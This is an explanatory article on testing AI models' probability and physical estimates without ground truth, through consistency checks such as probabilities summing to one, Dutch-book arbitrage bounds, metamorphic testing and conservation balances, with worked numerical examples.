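# Checking AI Estimates Against Known Constraints: Probabilities That Must Sum to One, Physical Bounds and Conservation Laws

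## How an estimate can be checked when the answer is unknown

People usually judge an estimate by comparing it with the correct answer, called the ground truth. For example, they compare a rain forecast with the next day's weather, or a predicted weight with the reading on a scale. A constraint check finds errors without that answer by testing whether one or more estimates satisfy a relation that the true values must satisfy. Researchers now apply such checks to probabilities given by language models and to physical quantities predicted by AI models of weather and molecules.

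Suppose an election can end in three ways: party A wins a majority, party B wins a majority, or neither does. Someone asks a language model for the probability of each outcome in three separate sessions, because a model asked for all three together could adjust them to add up. The answers are 60%, 40% and 20%. Exactly one of the outcomes will happen, so the probabilities should sum to 100%, but these sum to 120%. At least one of them must be wrong, and anyone can know this before the vote. The sum doesn't show which ones are wrong. The 60% could be right and the other two too high, or all three could be off. In every case, the overestimates must exceed any underestimates by a total of 20 percentage points.

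A set of outcomes of which exactly one must occur is a partition, and the violation is the difference between the estimates' total and 100%, here 20 points. A total above 100% is harder to explain away than one below it. If the model had answered 50%, 30% and 10%, the missing 10% could belong to an outcome left off the list, such as a cancelled election. A missing outcome cannot explain a total of 120%, which is impossible as long as no two of the outcomes can happen together.

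### The general form

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the idea in a general form. Take some questions x₁, …, xₙ whose true answers y₁, …, yₙ nobody knows. Let R be a relation among the questions and S a relation among the answers, chosen so that

if R(x₁, …, xₙ) holds, then S(y₁, …, yₙ) must hold.

The tester asks a model f the questions and records its outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). If R holds and every output is correct, the outputs must satisfy S. So if R holds and S fails, at least one output is wrong. In the election example, R is the fact that the three outcomes form a partition, and S is the requirement that their probabilities sum to one.

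Probabilities need more care because the true answer to "will party A win a majority?" is yes or no, not a percentage such as 60%. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) therefore require a rule to hold both for every way the events could turn out and for any correct probabilistic forecast. For sums, the second requirement follows from the first. If we code an outcome as 1 when it happens and 0 when it does not, the three codes sum to one in every possible election result. A correct set of probabilities is a weighted average of these possible results, so it also sums to one.

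One failed check shows that the estimates contain an error, but Fluri and colleagues stress that passing any number of checks does not show that the estimates are right. A model that answered 40%, 40% and 20% would pass and might still be badly mistaken about the election.

Software engineers reached the same idea much earlier. To test a program, they need a way to decide whether an output is correct, which they call an oracle, but many programs have no practical oracle. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed running the program again on a related input and comparing the two outputs. In one of their examples, a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network has a faulty line that overwrites the best distance found so far even when the new one is longer. The program returns 34 for the distance from point c to point a, which would be hard to check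 in a large network. Extra runs expose the fault by testing whether the distance from a back to c is the same, since the links can be travelled in both directions, and whether the two legs of the route through an intermediate point add up to the total.

Comparing runs can also catch a bug that checking a single answer would miss. Chen and colleagues describe a faulty program for solving simultaneous equations that happens to return a correct solution, so substituting the solution back into the equations reveals no error. Swapping two of the equations cannot change the solution, but after the swap the program reports that none exists.

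*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a preprint survey of 93 studies co-written by Chen, defines a metamorphic relation as a condition that any correct system must meet. It is hard to guarantee that a relation for ordinary language meets this definition. A typical one is that paraphrasing an input should leave the output unchanged. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni ran about 560,000 tests on three language models using 36 relations (*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, 2025). Terragni reports in *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) that the models failed 18% of the tests on average across the relations, but when the team examined 937 of the violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults. Some paraphrases had changed the meaning, and in other cases two different outputs were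 both acceptable.

Numerical constraints remove the second of these problems, since comparing 120% with 100% takes no judgement of meaning. The first remains, because two questions written as opposites may not be opposites, for instance if one is about winning the most votes and the other is about failing to win the most seats. Paleka and colleagues used another language model to reject sets of questions whose wording lacked the intended logical structure. This helps, though the screening model can also make mistakes.

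### Four kinds of constraint

*Equalities* fix a total exactly. For a partition into outcomes A₁, …, Aₙ,

P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ) = 1,

and the smallest partition, an event and its negation, gives P(A) + P(not A) = 1. A model that assigns 0.5 to a candidate's election and 0.7 to the election of somebody else breaks this rule by 0.2. The law of total probability ties an unconditional estimate to conditional ones:

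P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)).

Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that interest rates will rise, a 50% chance of a recession if they do, and a 20% chance of one if they don't. Its overall estimate for a recession must then be (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.15 + 0.14, or 29%. The two conditional estimates alone are enough to show that an overall estimate of 60% is inconsistent, because the overall figure must lie between 20% and 50% whatever the chance of a rate rise.

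*Inequalities* set a limit without fixing a value. If A cannot happen without B, then P(A) ≤ P(B): a hurricane cannot be more likely to strike Florida than to strike the United States. For two events that may or may not be connected, the probability that both happen obeys

max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

If P(A) = 0.7 and P(B) = 0.6, the probability of "A and B" can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. It can't exceed 0.6 because B happens whenever "A and B" does. It can't be below 0.3 because A fails 30% of the time and B fails 40% of the time, so at least one fails at most 70% of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.42, which is correct only if the events are independent, so a tester who required that answer would wrongly mark coherent models as inconsistent. The probability of "A or B" must be between 0.7 and 1.

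How much this check can catch depends on the probabilities of the individual events. If two events each have a probability of 0.95, the probability that both occur must be between 0.9 and 0.95, but if each has a probability of 0.5, it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

*Ranges* apply to a single estimate, x, which must lie between a lower limit L and an upper limit U:

L ≤ x ≤ U.

A mass cannot be negative, and an engine's efficiency, the share of the energy supplied that comes out as useful work, cannot exceed 100%. A tester can check a single estimate against limits like these without asking a second question, but must apply each limit to the right quantity. A heat pump can deliver three units of heat for each unit of electricity because it draws the rest from the air or ground outside, so the 100% limit does not apply to that ratio.

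*Balances* connect amounts at different times:

stock at the end − stock at the start = inflow − outflow.

If a reservoir holds 50 million cubic metres of water at the start of a month, receives 12 million and loses 9 million, it must hold 53 million at the end. If a model predicts the first three figures but gives 58 million for the last, 5 million cubic metres are unaccounted for. Many such balances rest on a conservation law, a physical rule that a total such as mass or energy changes only by what enters or leaves the system. The check depends on a complete list of flows. If the tester forgot evaporation, even perfect estimates would fail the check, and the gap would equal the amount of water that evaporated.

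### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

A set of stated probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. A bettor facing an incoherent set can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that profits whatever happens. A set can be incoherent even if every pair in it passes a check. Suppose a model gives three events a probability of 0.4 each and gives each pair zero probability of happening together. Each pair satisfies the bounds on conjunctions, but the three estimates together are incoherent because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events cannot sum to more than 1, and these sum to 1.2.

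Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. Accuracy is closeness to what occurs. Forecasters commonly measure it with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes coded 0 or 1, where lower is better. If party A wins its majority, the 60%, 40% and 20% from the election give squared errors of 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04 and a Brier score of 0.12. Always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.25. Unlike coherence, calibration and the Brier score can be checked only after the outcomes are known.

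Any one of the three properties can fail while the other two hold. Accuracy can fail alone when, for example, questions have three possible labels, each correct a third of the time. A system that always gives every label a probability of 1/3 is calibrated but conveys nothing about any particular case. Li, He and Li (2026) point out in *Beyond Calibration*, a preprint on testing probabilities with linked questions, that such a system also satisfies all their identities if it gives 2/3 to every complement. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), also a preprint, Matta, Naphade and Zou similarly object that trivial constant predictors satisfy calibration, and that calibration does not measure internal consistency.

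An underconfident forecaster can be poorly calibrated even when the probabilities are coherent and the accuracy score is good. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to each of a long series of events and 10% to each event's negation, and all the events happen. Each pair of probabilities sums to one, and the Brier score is an excellent 0.01. But the forecasts are poorly calibrated, because about one in ten events given 90% should not happen.

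An example in which only coherence fails is harder to construct, because coherence and calibration overlap. If a model's answers summed to 120% in every three-way election, its average stated probability would be 40%, but exactly one in three of the outcomes it rated would come true. Adding up the answers reveals this calibration error before the votes are counted. Li and colleagues likewise note that when the partition is known, the systematic part of an incoherence is also miscalibration. Coherence can fail alone only if the violations cancel on average.

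Suppose a model makes forecasts for a dry region on 1,000 days. On 500 days the air pressure is high and it never rains. On the other 500 the pressure is low and it rains on 50. When asked "will it rain?", the model uses the pressure and answers 0% or 10%. When asked "will it stay dry?" in another session, it doesn't use the pressure and always answers 95%. Every answer is calibrated, since it stays dry on 950 of the 1,000 days, and the Brier score across both questions is about 0.046. Yet the two answers sum to 95% on every high-pressure day and 105% on every low-pressure day, an error that a calibration report would not show.

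Beliefs can also be coherent but absurd. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), a preprint on forecasts of stock returns, gives the example of a forecaster whose beliefs are perfectly coherent but who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%.

### Where there is no answer to wait for

A test that such a forecaster can pass is a poor substitute for checking estimates against the true answers when those are available. The test is useful when the answers come late, are missing, or are too hard for the people judging the estimates to work out.

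Distant forecasts are the clearest case. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, more than three years after they wrote them, and a tester can score a model on them the same day. The usual alternative is to ask about past events. That works badly for new kinds of event that have no suitable precedents, and when nobody outside the developer knows what was in the model's training data, because the model may remember the result. Constraint checks are also limited when a forecast can change the outcome it concerns, as when a prediction of an easy victory keeps voters at home. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet handle such forecasts.

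No one will ever observe some of the quantities that models estimate. Fluri and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a suspect will reoffend if released. If the court jails the suspect, no one learns whether the prediction was right. The researchers could still test whether a model became more willing to grant bail when they made the suspect's criminal record worse. The rule that a worse record should never help comes from law and common sense rather than arithmetic, so a violation is a little less conclusive than probabilities that sum to 120%, though it would be hard to defend in court.

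Some systems, such as chess engines, outperform the people who would check their work. No grandmaster can say whether an engine's evaluation of a complicated position is correct to within a few points, but a beginner can see that if White and Black swap positions and the turn passes with them, the player to move has the same prospects as before. Fluri and colleagues applied rules of this kind to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman engine, and found a small number of positions where its evaluations contradicted each other by a wide margin.

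## What a broken constraint proves in theory

If a chess engine contradicts itself about a position, at least one of its evaluations is wrong, but a tester can't tell how wrong from the contradiction alone. With numerical estimates, the size of a violation sets a minimum on the size of the error. A tester can also replace an incoherent set of probabilities, before anyone knows the outcome, with a set that will score better whatever happens. Much of this theory goes back to Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician who in 1937 asked what would happen to people who had to accept bets at the probabilities they stated.

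### De Finetti's theorem and the best Dutch book

Suppose a model assigns probabilities p₁, …, pₙ to the events E₁, …, Eₙ, and a bettor can buy or sell bets on each event at a price equal to its probability. If an event is priced at 0.4, the buyer of one unit pays the seller 0.4 and receives 1 from the seller if the event happens. De Finetti proved that, for a finite collection of events, the bettor can construct a Dutch book if and only if the probabilities are incoherent.

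One direction of the proof is short. If a single probability distribution produces all the stated probabilities, every trade has an average profit of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of trades. A combination with an average profit of zero cannot make money in every case.

The other direction is easiest to see as geometry. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) treats a forecast for n events as a point with n coordinates. Each way the events can turn out is also a point, with a 1 for each event that happens and a 0 for each that doesn't. The coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of these outcome points. For the three-way election, the outcome points are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the coherent forecasts fill the flat triangle between them. The forecast (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) lies off the triangle.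 A flat surface can always separate an incoherent forecast from the coherent ones, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the bettor's stakes.

To find the most profitable stakes, Andrews and Sarkar divide the possibilities into atoms, the finest outcomes that the events can tell apart. An incidence matrix M has a row for each event and a column for each atom, with Mᵢⱼ = 1 if event i happens in atom j and 0 if it doesn't. Let bᵢ be the stake on event i, negative for a sale. The bettor's profit in atom j is

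b₁(M₁ⱼ − p₁) + … + bₙ(Mₙⱼ − pₙ).

A bettor with no limit on stakes could increase the profit from a winning combination indefinitely, so the stakes must satisfy |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1. The arbitrage profit is the largest g for which some permitted stakes earn at least g in every atom. Finding it is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear quantity within linear limits. The cap can be made linear by writing each stake as a purchase minus a sale, neither of them negative.

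Andrews and Sarkar publish an example from a model that forecast the next day's return on a stock. The return, z, is in units of its recent standard deviation, and three of the events matter:

| Event | Stated probability | Atom: −1 ≤ z < 0 | Atom: 0 ≤ z < 1 | Atom: any other return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ z < 0 | 0.4000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 ≤ z < 1 | 0.3833 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 ≤ z < 1 | 0.8167 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

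The wide range consists of the two narrow ones, whose probabilities add up to 0.7833. The model's estimate for the wide range is 0.0334 higher than that. A bettor can buy a bet on each narrow range that pays a third of a unit, for 0.2611 in total, and sell the same size bet on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls in either narrow range, the bettor collects a third of a unit and owes a third. If it falls elsewhere, none of the bets pay out, so the bettor keeps the 0.0111 difference in every case.

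Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual of this one looks for the coherent forecast closest to the stated one, where distance means the largest change to any single probability:

minimum over distributions π of maximum over i of |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ|.

Here π assigns a probability to each atom, and Mπ lists the resulting event probabilities. In the stock example, raising the probabilities of the two narrow ranges and lowering that of the wide one, each by 0.0111, is the smallest adjustment that makes the three consistent. The two problems have the same value because the bettor's worst atom is as bad as the bettor's worst distribution over atoms, and the minimax theorem lets us fix the distribution before the bettor chooses a bet. A bettor who knew that distribution would put the whole stake on the event with the largest gap and make a profit equal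 to that gap.

### How large the error must be

The figure of 0.0111 is also a minimum for the model's error, and the argument for this doesn't need bets or even probabilities. Suppose the true values satisfy a linear constraint

a₁y₁ + … + aₙyₙ = c,

and that putting the estimates x₁, …, xₙ in their place gives c + d. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

d = a₁(x₁ − y₁) + … + aₙ(xₙ − yₙ).

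If no estimate were off by more than e, the right-hand side could not be larger in size than e(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|). Therefore

largest error ≥ |d| / (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

The stock forecasts miss their constraint by 0.0334 and have three coefficients of size 1, so at least one forecast is off by 0.0111 or more. The election forecasts miss theirs by 0.2, so at least one is off by about 0.067 or more. For an inequality, d is how far the estimates exceed the limit, and the same bound holds.

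The same reasoning applies to a mass balance. In the reservoir example, the predicted final stock was 5 million cubic metres too high to match the starting stock, the inflow and the outflow. Each of these four figures has a coefficient of 1 or −1 in the balance, so at least one of them is wrong by 1.25 million or more. The balance alone can't prove a larger error, because changing each figure by 1.25 million in the right direction would close the gap. But if reliable gauges supplied the starting stock and the two flows, the errors in those figures are close to zero, so the predicted final stock must be wrong by nearly 5 million.

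A bet is a linear constraint in disguise. For any stakes b, every coherent forecast q satisfies

b₁q₁ + … + bₙqₙ ≥ the smallest value of b₁M₁ⱼ + … + bₙMₙⱼ over the atoms j,

and the guaranteed profit is the amount by which the stated probabilities fall short of this. With total stakes of one, the division by the coefficients has already happened. The arbitrage profit is therefore the best lower bound on the largest error that any linear constraint among these events can give. It applies whether the probabilities are compared with a correct probabilistic forecast or with the outcomes themselves, coded 0 and 1, since both are coherent.

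Some rules aren't linear. The law of total probability, for example, multiplies one estimate by another, so the simple division does not apply when the model supplies both. A tester can avoid this problem by asking for joint probabilities instead of conditional ones, because P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) is linear.

### A forecast that scores better in every outcome

The minimum error shows that a forecast is wrong but doesn't provide a better one. Predd and colleagues prove that a better forecast always exists, provided that the penalty for errors comes from a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, people get the lowest expected penalty only by stating the probability they believe. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, but absolute error isn't, because someone who believes a probability is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for saying 0.6 and only 0.47 for saying 0.65.

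Their theorem has two parts. For any continuous proper scoring rule, with the penalties added up over the events:

- If a forecast is incoherent, some coherent forecast has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome.
- If a forecast is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in every possible outcome.

In the election, the probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 sum to 1.2, which is 0.2 too high. Subtracting a third of the excess, about 0.0667, from each gives 0.5333, 0.3333 and 0.1333.

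| Result | Total squared error before | Total squared error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins a majority | 0.3600 | 0.3467 | 0.0133 |
| B wins a majority | 0.7600 | 0.7467 | 0.0133 |
| Neither does | 1.1600 | 1.1467 | 0.0133 |

The reduction is the same in each row because of Pythagoras' theorem. The new forecast is the point of the triangle nearest to the old one, so the line between them meets the triangle at a right angle. The squared distance from the old forecast to any outcome therefore equals the squared distance from the new forecast to that outcome plus the squared length of the connecting line, 3 × 0.0667², or 0.0133. When the nearest point lies on an edge of the coherent region, the reduction can be larger for some outcomes but is never smaller than the squared length of that line. Predd and colleagues extend this argument to other proper rules by replacing squared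 distance with a more general divergence.

The guarantee covers the total squared error, not each estimate. If party A wins, the corrected estimate of 0.5333 was worse than the original 0.6. The gain also shrinks with the square of the violation, so correcting an excess of 2 percentage points instead of 20 would reduce the total squared error by only 0.00013. And many coherent forecasts can do worse than the incoherent one. If party A wins, a coherent forecast of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 has a total squared error of 0.96, against 0.36 for the original.

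The best repair also depends on the loss function used to measure error. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proves that, for a given loss function of a suitable kind, an incoherent set of probabilities has a unique closest coherent set whenever some coherent set is a finite loss away. The closest set can change with the loss function. With a logarithmic penalty on each event, the repaired election forecast is about 0.52, 0.33 and 0.15. We can't tell from the model's answers which of the two repairs is closer to the truth.

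Predd and colleagues assume that the total penalty is the sum of a separate penalty for each event. According to *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), later proofs reach similar conclusions under much weaker conditions, so the case for coherence does not depend on this assumption.

### Errors without an address

None of these results identifies which estimate is wrong. The preprint *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) proves this for calibration. Suppose a model always answers 0.8 to "will A happen?" and 0.8 to "will A fail to happen?". Either answer alone could be perfectly calibrated, but together they exceed 1 by 0.6, so at least one has a calibration error of 0.3 or more. A tester still learns nothing about the first answer alone, because A may happen 80% of the time, in which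 case the whole error is in the second answer. Finding which answer is wrong requires outside information. For example, if past results showed that the first answer was within 0.1 of the true frequency, the second would have to be off by at least 0.5.

Kato also shows that the average violation can exaggerate how much miscalibration the answers prove. Suppose a model meets four kinds of input equally often and answers "A?" and "not A?" as follows: 0 and 0.5; 1 and 0.5; 0 and 0.75; 1 and 0.25. The sums miss 1 by 0.375 on average, or 0.1875 per answer, but the calibration error can be smaller than 0.1875. Suppose A happens exactly when the first answer is 1. Then the answers to the first question have no error. "Not A" comes true half of the times the model gives it 0.5, as calibration requires. It always comes true when the model gives it 0.75 and never when the model gives it 0.25, an error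 of 0.25 on half of the inputs. Averaged over both questions, the calibration error is 0.0625, a third of the violation per answer. The answers of 0.5 are still poor forecasts for each input, but a calibration test doesn't detect this because it pools all occasions on which the model gave the same number.

A perfect score on these checks is very weak evidence that a model's estimates are accurate, as shown by the forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by 150%. Dragonevskiy (2026) points out in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a preprint without external peer review, that a model with a consistent set of flat-Earth beliefs would also give a bettor nothing to exploit.

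Dragonevskiy also describes giving 0.5 to everything as coherent. That is right for statements paired with their opposites, but not in general, because three mutually exclusive outcomes at 0.5 each add up to 1.5. A tester can therefore catch this empty answer by including partitions with more than two outcomes. A model that answered 1/3 to each of three outcomes would still pass, so a richer set of questions makes vacuous answers harder to give but doesn't rule them out.

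### The choice of events and the cost of checking them

How incoherent a model appears depends on which questions it is asked. With only "A wins" at 0.6 and "B wins" at 0.4, the election forecasts are coherent and the arbitrage profit is zero. Adding "neither wins" at 0.2 raises the profit to 0.067. If the model also gives 0.7 for "A does not win", the profit rises to 0.15, even though its first three answers haven't changed. That is half of the 0.3 by which its probabilities for "A wins" and "A does not win" together exceed 1. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, adding events can never lower the profit, so a comparison between two models is fair only if both answered the same questions.

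The arbitrage profit also depends on how stakes are capped. If the cap applies to the total staked, spreading an excess of 0.2 over ten outcomes instead of three lowers the profit from 0.067 to 0.02, although the probabilities still add up to 1.2. This is correct for a measure of the largest error, since ten small errors could explain the excess. Kato caps each stake separately, so a bettor can stake the full amount on every event at once, and the profit corresponds to a weighted sum of the adjustments needed. The two measures can rank two models differently when one has a single large inconsistency and the other has many small ones.

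Adding questions also makes the calculation harder. When n events have no logical connection, they divide the possibilities into 2ⁿ atoms, which is 1,024 for ten events and more than a billion for thirty. Logical connections reduce the number. Andrews and Sarkar's 14 questions about the next day's stock return all concern combinations of four ranges, so their matrix has only four columns. But Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou showed in 1988 that deciding whether stated probabilities are coherent is NP-complete for arbitrary collections of events. No known method solves every such problem in a time that grows only as a power of its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

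This difficulty is in certifying that all the answers are coherent. Finding a violation can be trivial, because two contradictory answers are enough, even if the tester leaves many other questions unchecked.

### Bettors who can look at only a few events

Dragonevskiy builds a theory on that asymmetry by limiting the bettor. A bettor of level k may combine trades on at most k statements, and only where those statements fit a known rule, such as a statement and its negation at level 2, or "A", "B" and "A and B" at level 3. The most this bettor can earn equals the largest violation within any one of these groups. A hundred statements contain 161,700 groups of three, each with at most eight atoms, which a computer can check quickly, while the full problem could involve 2¹⁰⁰ atoms.

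In the election example, a bettor who can trade only two of the three outcomes earns nothing, because any two of the probabilities add up to at most 1, which is all that the rules require of two mutually exclusive events. A bettor who can trade all three earns 0.067. A profit at any level proves incoherence, but when the bettor can combine only a limited number of statements, a profit of zero may mean either that the probabilities are coherent or that the contradiction involves more statements than the limit allows.

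Most of the mathematics here is old, as Dragonevskiy acknowledges. A useful addition extends Predd and colleagues' theorem to partial repairs. If a tester enforces only some of the constraints and moves the estimates to the nearest point that satisfies them, the total squared error still falls in every possible outcome. This is because the region allowed by fewer constraints is still convex and still contains every outcome point, so the same geometric argument applies. A forecaster who lacks the resources for the full check can therefore fix the violations found so far without increasing the total squared error.

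Dragonevskiy proposes a definition of understanding: a model understands a vocabulary to a certain degree if bettors of a given level cannot earn more than a given amount from its answers about that vocabulary. The theorems don't depend on this definition, and the flat-Earth believer is a good reason to resist it. Dragonevskiy accepts that the definition covers only how a model connects statements with each other, not how it connects them with the world.

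A second result concerns the same question asked in different wording. Suppose half the authors in the training texts assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it wrote 75% of the texts in one style and 25% of the texts in another. A model that reproduced these texts perfectly would give the claim a probability of 0.75 when asked in the first style and 0.25 when asked in the second. A bettor could buy at 0.25 and sell at 0.75, making the same profit whether or not the claim is true. Dragonevskiy gives the profit as the whole difference, 0.5, which counts a full unit on each side. If total stakes are capped at one, the profit is 0.25.

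More training data of the same kind would not remove the gap, because the model already copies its source perfectly. One could object that the model has done nothing wrong, since style was evidence about the author. Dragonevskiy replies that a user's choice of wording is not evidence about the claim. This is reasonable, but it makes the test depend on a person judging that two phrasings ask the same thing, and in many paraphrase tests that judgement is wrong. The argument also concerns an idealised model trained only to predict text, so it does not estimate the gap in a commercial system that has had further training.

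A third result, on chains of reasoning, supports less than Dragonevskiy claims. If a conclusion follows from certain premises, a coherent forecaster's doubt about the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the doubts about the premises. If a chain starts from a statement held at 0.99 and takes ten steps, each adding a premise held at 0.99, the doubts add up to 0.11, so the conclusion must have a probability of at least 0.89. Dragonevskiy infers that overconfidence in a conclusion gives a bettor a guaranteed profit, but the result sets only a minimum. A forecaster who gave the conclusion 0.999 would still be coherent, because it might be true for reasons unrelated to the premises. Overconfidence becomes exploitable only if another constraint sets a maximum, for instance if the conclusion cannot be true unless every premise is.

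### Predictions before and after new evidence

Asking a question twice can also expose a contradiction when the model gets new information in between. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, a preprint by Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), calls a model coherent in this sense if its current prediction equals the average, under its own probabilities, of its predictions after seeing new data. Suppose a model gives party A a 60% chance of a majority and gives equal chances to the next poll being good or bad for the party. Its estimate is 80% after a good poll and 60% after a bad one. The average is 70%, which doesn't match the current 60%.

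A bettor who buys at 0.60 now and sells after the poll gains 0.20 if the poll is good and nothing if it is bad. Adding a side bet of 0.2 units against a good poll, at the model's own even odds, makes the gain 0.10 either way. Reason and colleagues calculate that a bettor can be sure of taking at most D/(1 + D) of a model's starting wealth, where D is the distance between the current prediction and the average later one. Here D is 0.10, so the share is about 9%.

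The test applies the law of total probability to the answers a model actually gives after receiving the data, which can differ from the conditional probabilities it would state in advance. At least one of the model's figures must be wrong, but it could be the 60% given today, the even odds on the poll or one of the later predictions. Reason and colleagues stress that replacing the current prediction with the average of the later ones makes the predictions consistent but not necessarily accurate, since the later predictions may be the wrong ones.

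### From probabilities to choices

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes extending the approach to what models choose. De Finetti's theorem belongs to a family of results in economics showing that behaviour satisfies certain conditions if and only if some consistent aim could explain it. The conditions are therefore a fair test, because anyone with a consistent aim will pass, and a complete one, because when a model's answers pass, no other test of the same answers can show that they are inconsistent in that sense.

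For purchases, the relevant result is a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose a model shops for someone with $5. When apples cost $1 and loaves $2, it buys one apple and two loaves. Two apples and one loaf would have cost only $4, so it must prefer what it bought. When the prices are swapped, it buys two apples and one loaf for $5, although one apple and two loaves would have cost $4. No stable preference in which more is better can explain both purchases. A standard index measures how far the budgets must shrink before the contradiction disappears. The index is 0.8 here, the ratio of $4 to $5, and 1 for a consistent shopper.

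Andrews discusses a flaw in this index, which can equal 1 for an inconsistent shopper when an alternative costs exactly as much as the chosen goods. Such ties have zero probability if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range.

A more demanding test, by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, checks whether one set of beliefs and one attitude to money could explain a series of choices under uncertainty. Suppose a model can buy claims that pay $1 if it rains tomorrow and claims that pay $1 if it stays dry. In one session it has $32, rain claims cost $2 and dry claims $1, and it buys 11 rain claims and 10 dry ones. In another it has $5, the prices are reversed, and it buys one rain claim and two dry ones. These purchases pass Afriat's test, because the first would have cost $31 in the second session, when the model had only $5. But in both sessions the model bought more of the more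 expensive claim. A buyer who dislikes risk would do that in the first session only if rain seemed at least twice as likely as dry weather, and in the second only if dry weather seemed at least twice as likely as rain. The implied chance of rain is therefore at least 2/3 in the first session and at most 1/3 in the second. By the general bound, at least one of these is off by at least 1/6.

The model never stated a probability, so this test can detect beliefs that a question about rain would miss, but it requires extra assumptions. A model acting for a farmer who needs more money in a drought might value a dollar more in dry weather than in wet, which could make its purchases sensible. Andrews notes that the condition also excludes a preference for known risks over unknown ones, which some people consider prudent. A violation therefore shows only that the beliefs and the assumptions can't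 all be right, whereas probabilities that add up to 120% are wrong regardless of how money is valued.

Afriat's test also differs from a constraint check because there is no true preference outside the shopper that a purchase could get wrong. The grocery example therefore shows that the purchases are inconsistent, but there is no correct answer from which to measure a minimum distance. The inconsistency may still matter to the person whose money the model spends.

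Andrews' paper contains proofs and proposals but no new experiments. It cites Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong, who reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on the shopping index in each of four kinds of decision, better than people in similar experiments. Those tests involved only two goods and few budgets, which allows fewer contradictions than a larger set of choices would. Andrews found no study that had applied Echenique and Saito's condition, or a related one, to a language model's choices.

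## How violations are scored and separated from noise

Researchers have tested stated probabilities far more often than choices. A gap in such a test can come from the model's judgement, a badly written question, a misread answer or random variation between sessions. The theory takes the questions and answers as given, so a tester must deal with the last three causes separately.

### Building linked questions

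Paleka and colleagues automated the work for forecasts. They took some base questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and had a language model write others from news articles or a list of topics. Each question has a title, a deadline and a paragraph of criteria for a yes answer. A language model discarded questions that were vague or whose title didn't fit the criteria, which left 242 of the more than 500 from the forecasting sites. News articles mostly report events that happened, so the answer to questions based on them would usually be yes. To correct this, the team had a model write variants about other people, places or companies.

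A language model then turned the base questions into linked sets. A question could be paired with its negation, or two questions could be grouped with a third asking whether both answers are yes and a fourth asking whether either is. Random combinations can be absurd, such as SpaceX's value in 2030 given the growth of Sri Lanka's rice production by 2040, so the team had a model score 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and kept the best 200 for each rule. They used another prompt to reject sets that lacked the intended logic. Finally, the team asked the forecasting model each remaining question separately and scored the answers. Each combined question therefore had to repeat every condition from the original questions that affects the answer.

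Some models are much less coherent when questions are asked separately. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 of their stock questions into one query, the incoherence of the model they studied most closely fell almost to the level that rounding would cause, though this doesn't help users who ask one question at a time.

### False violations

Suppose a tester pairs "Will the central bank raise interest rates in June?" with "Will the central bank cut interest rates in June?" and treats the second as the negation of the first. If the true chances are 25% for a rise, 15% for a cut and 60% for no change, a perfect forecaster answers 25% and 15%. These answers sum to 40%, so the test reports a 60-point violation even though both are correct.

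Deadlines cause subtler errors. Paleka and colleagues publish an example question about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars. Its title sets the deadline as before 2030, but its criteria accept a landing up to 31 December 2030. If someone wrote the negation from the title alone, a landing during 2030 would make the answer to both questions yes. If the chance of a landing were 4% before 2030 and 7% by the end of 2030, the correct probabilities for the two questions would be 7% and 96%, which add up to 103%. The extra 3 percentage points are the chance of a landing during 2030.

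To reduce such errors, Paleka and colleagues' software calculates the deadline of a combined question, usually the latest of the original questions' deadlines, instead of letting a language model choose it. This deadline determines when the combined answer becomes available, but the criteria must still give each event its own deadline. Otherwise, an event due by June could count if it happened in December.

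Implications are also easy to get wrong. One example in the checking model's instructions pairs the question of whether at least half the world's population will live in Asia by 2050 with the question of whether Asia will have at least 3 billion residents. The first implies the second only if the world then has at least 6 billion people, so the checker should reject the pair. It should also reject a pair in which the second question merely defines the same event more vaguely. A pair that lowers the threshold for an epidemic from 15 infections per 100,000 people to 10 is acceptable, because any infection rate that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one.

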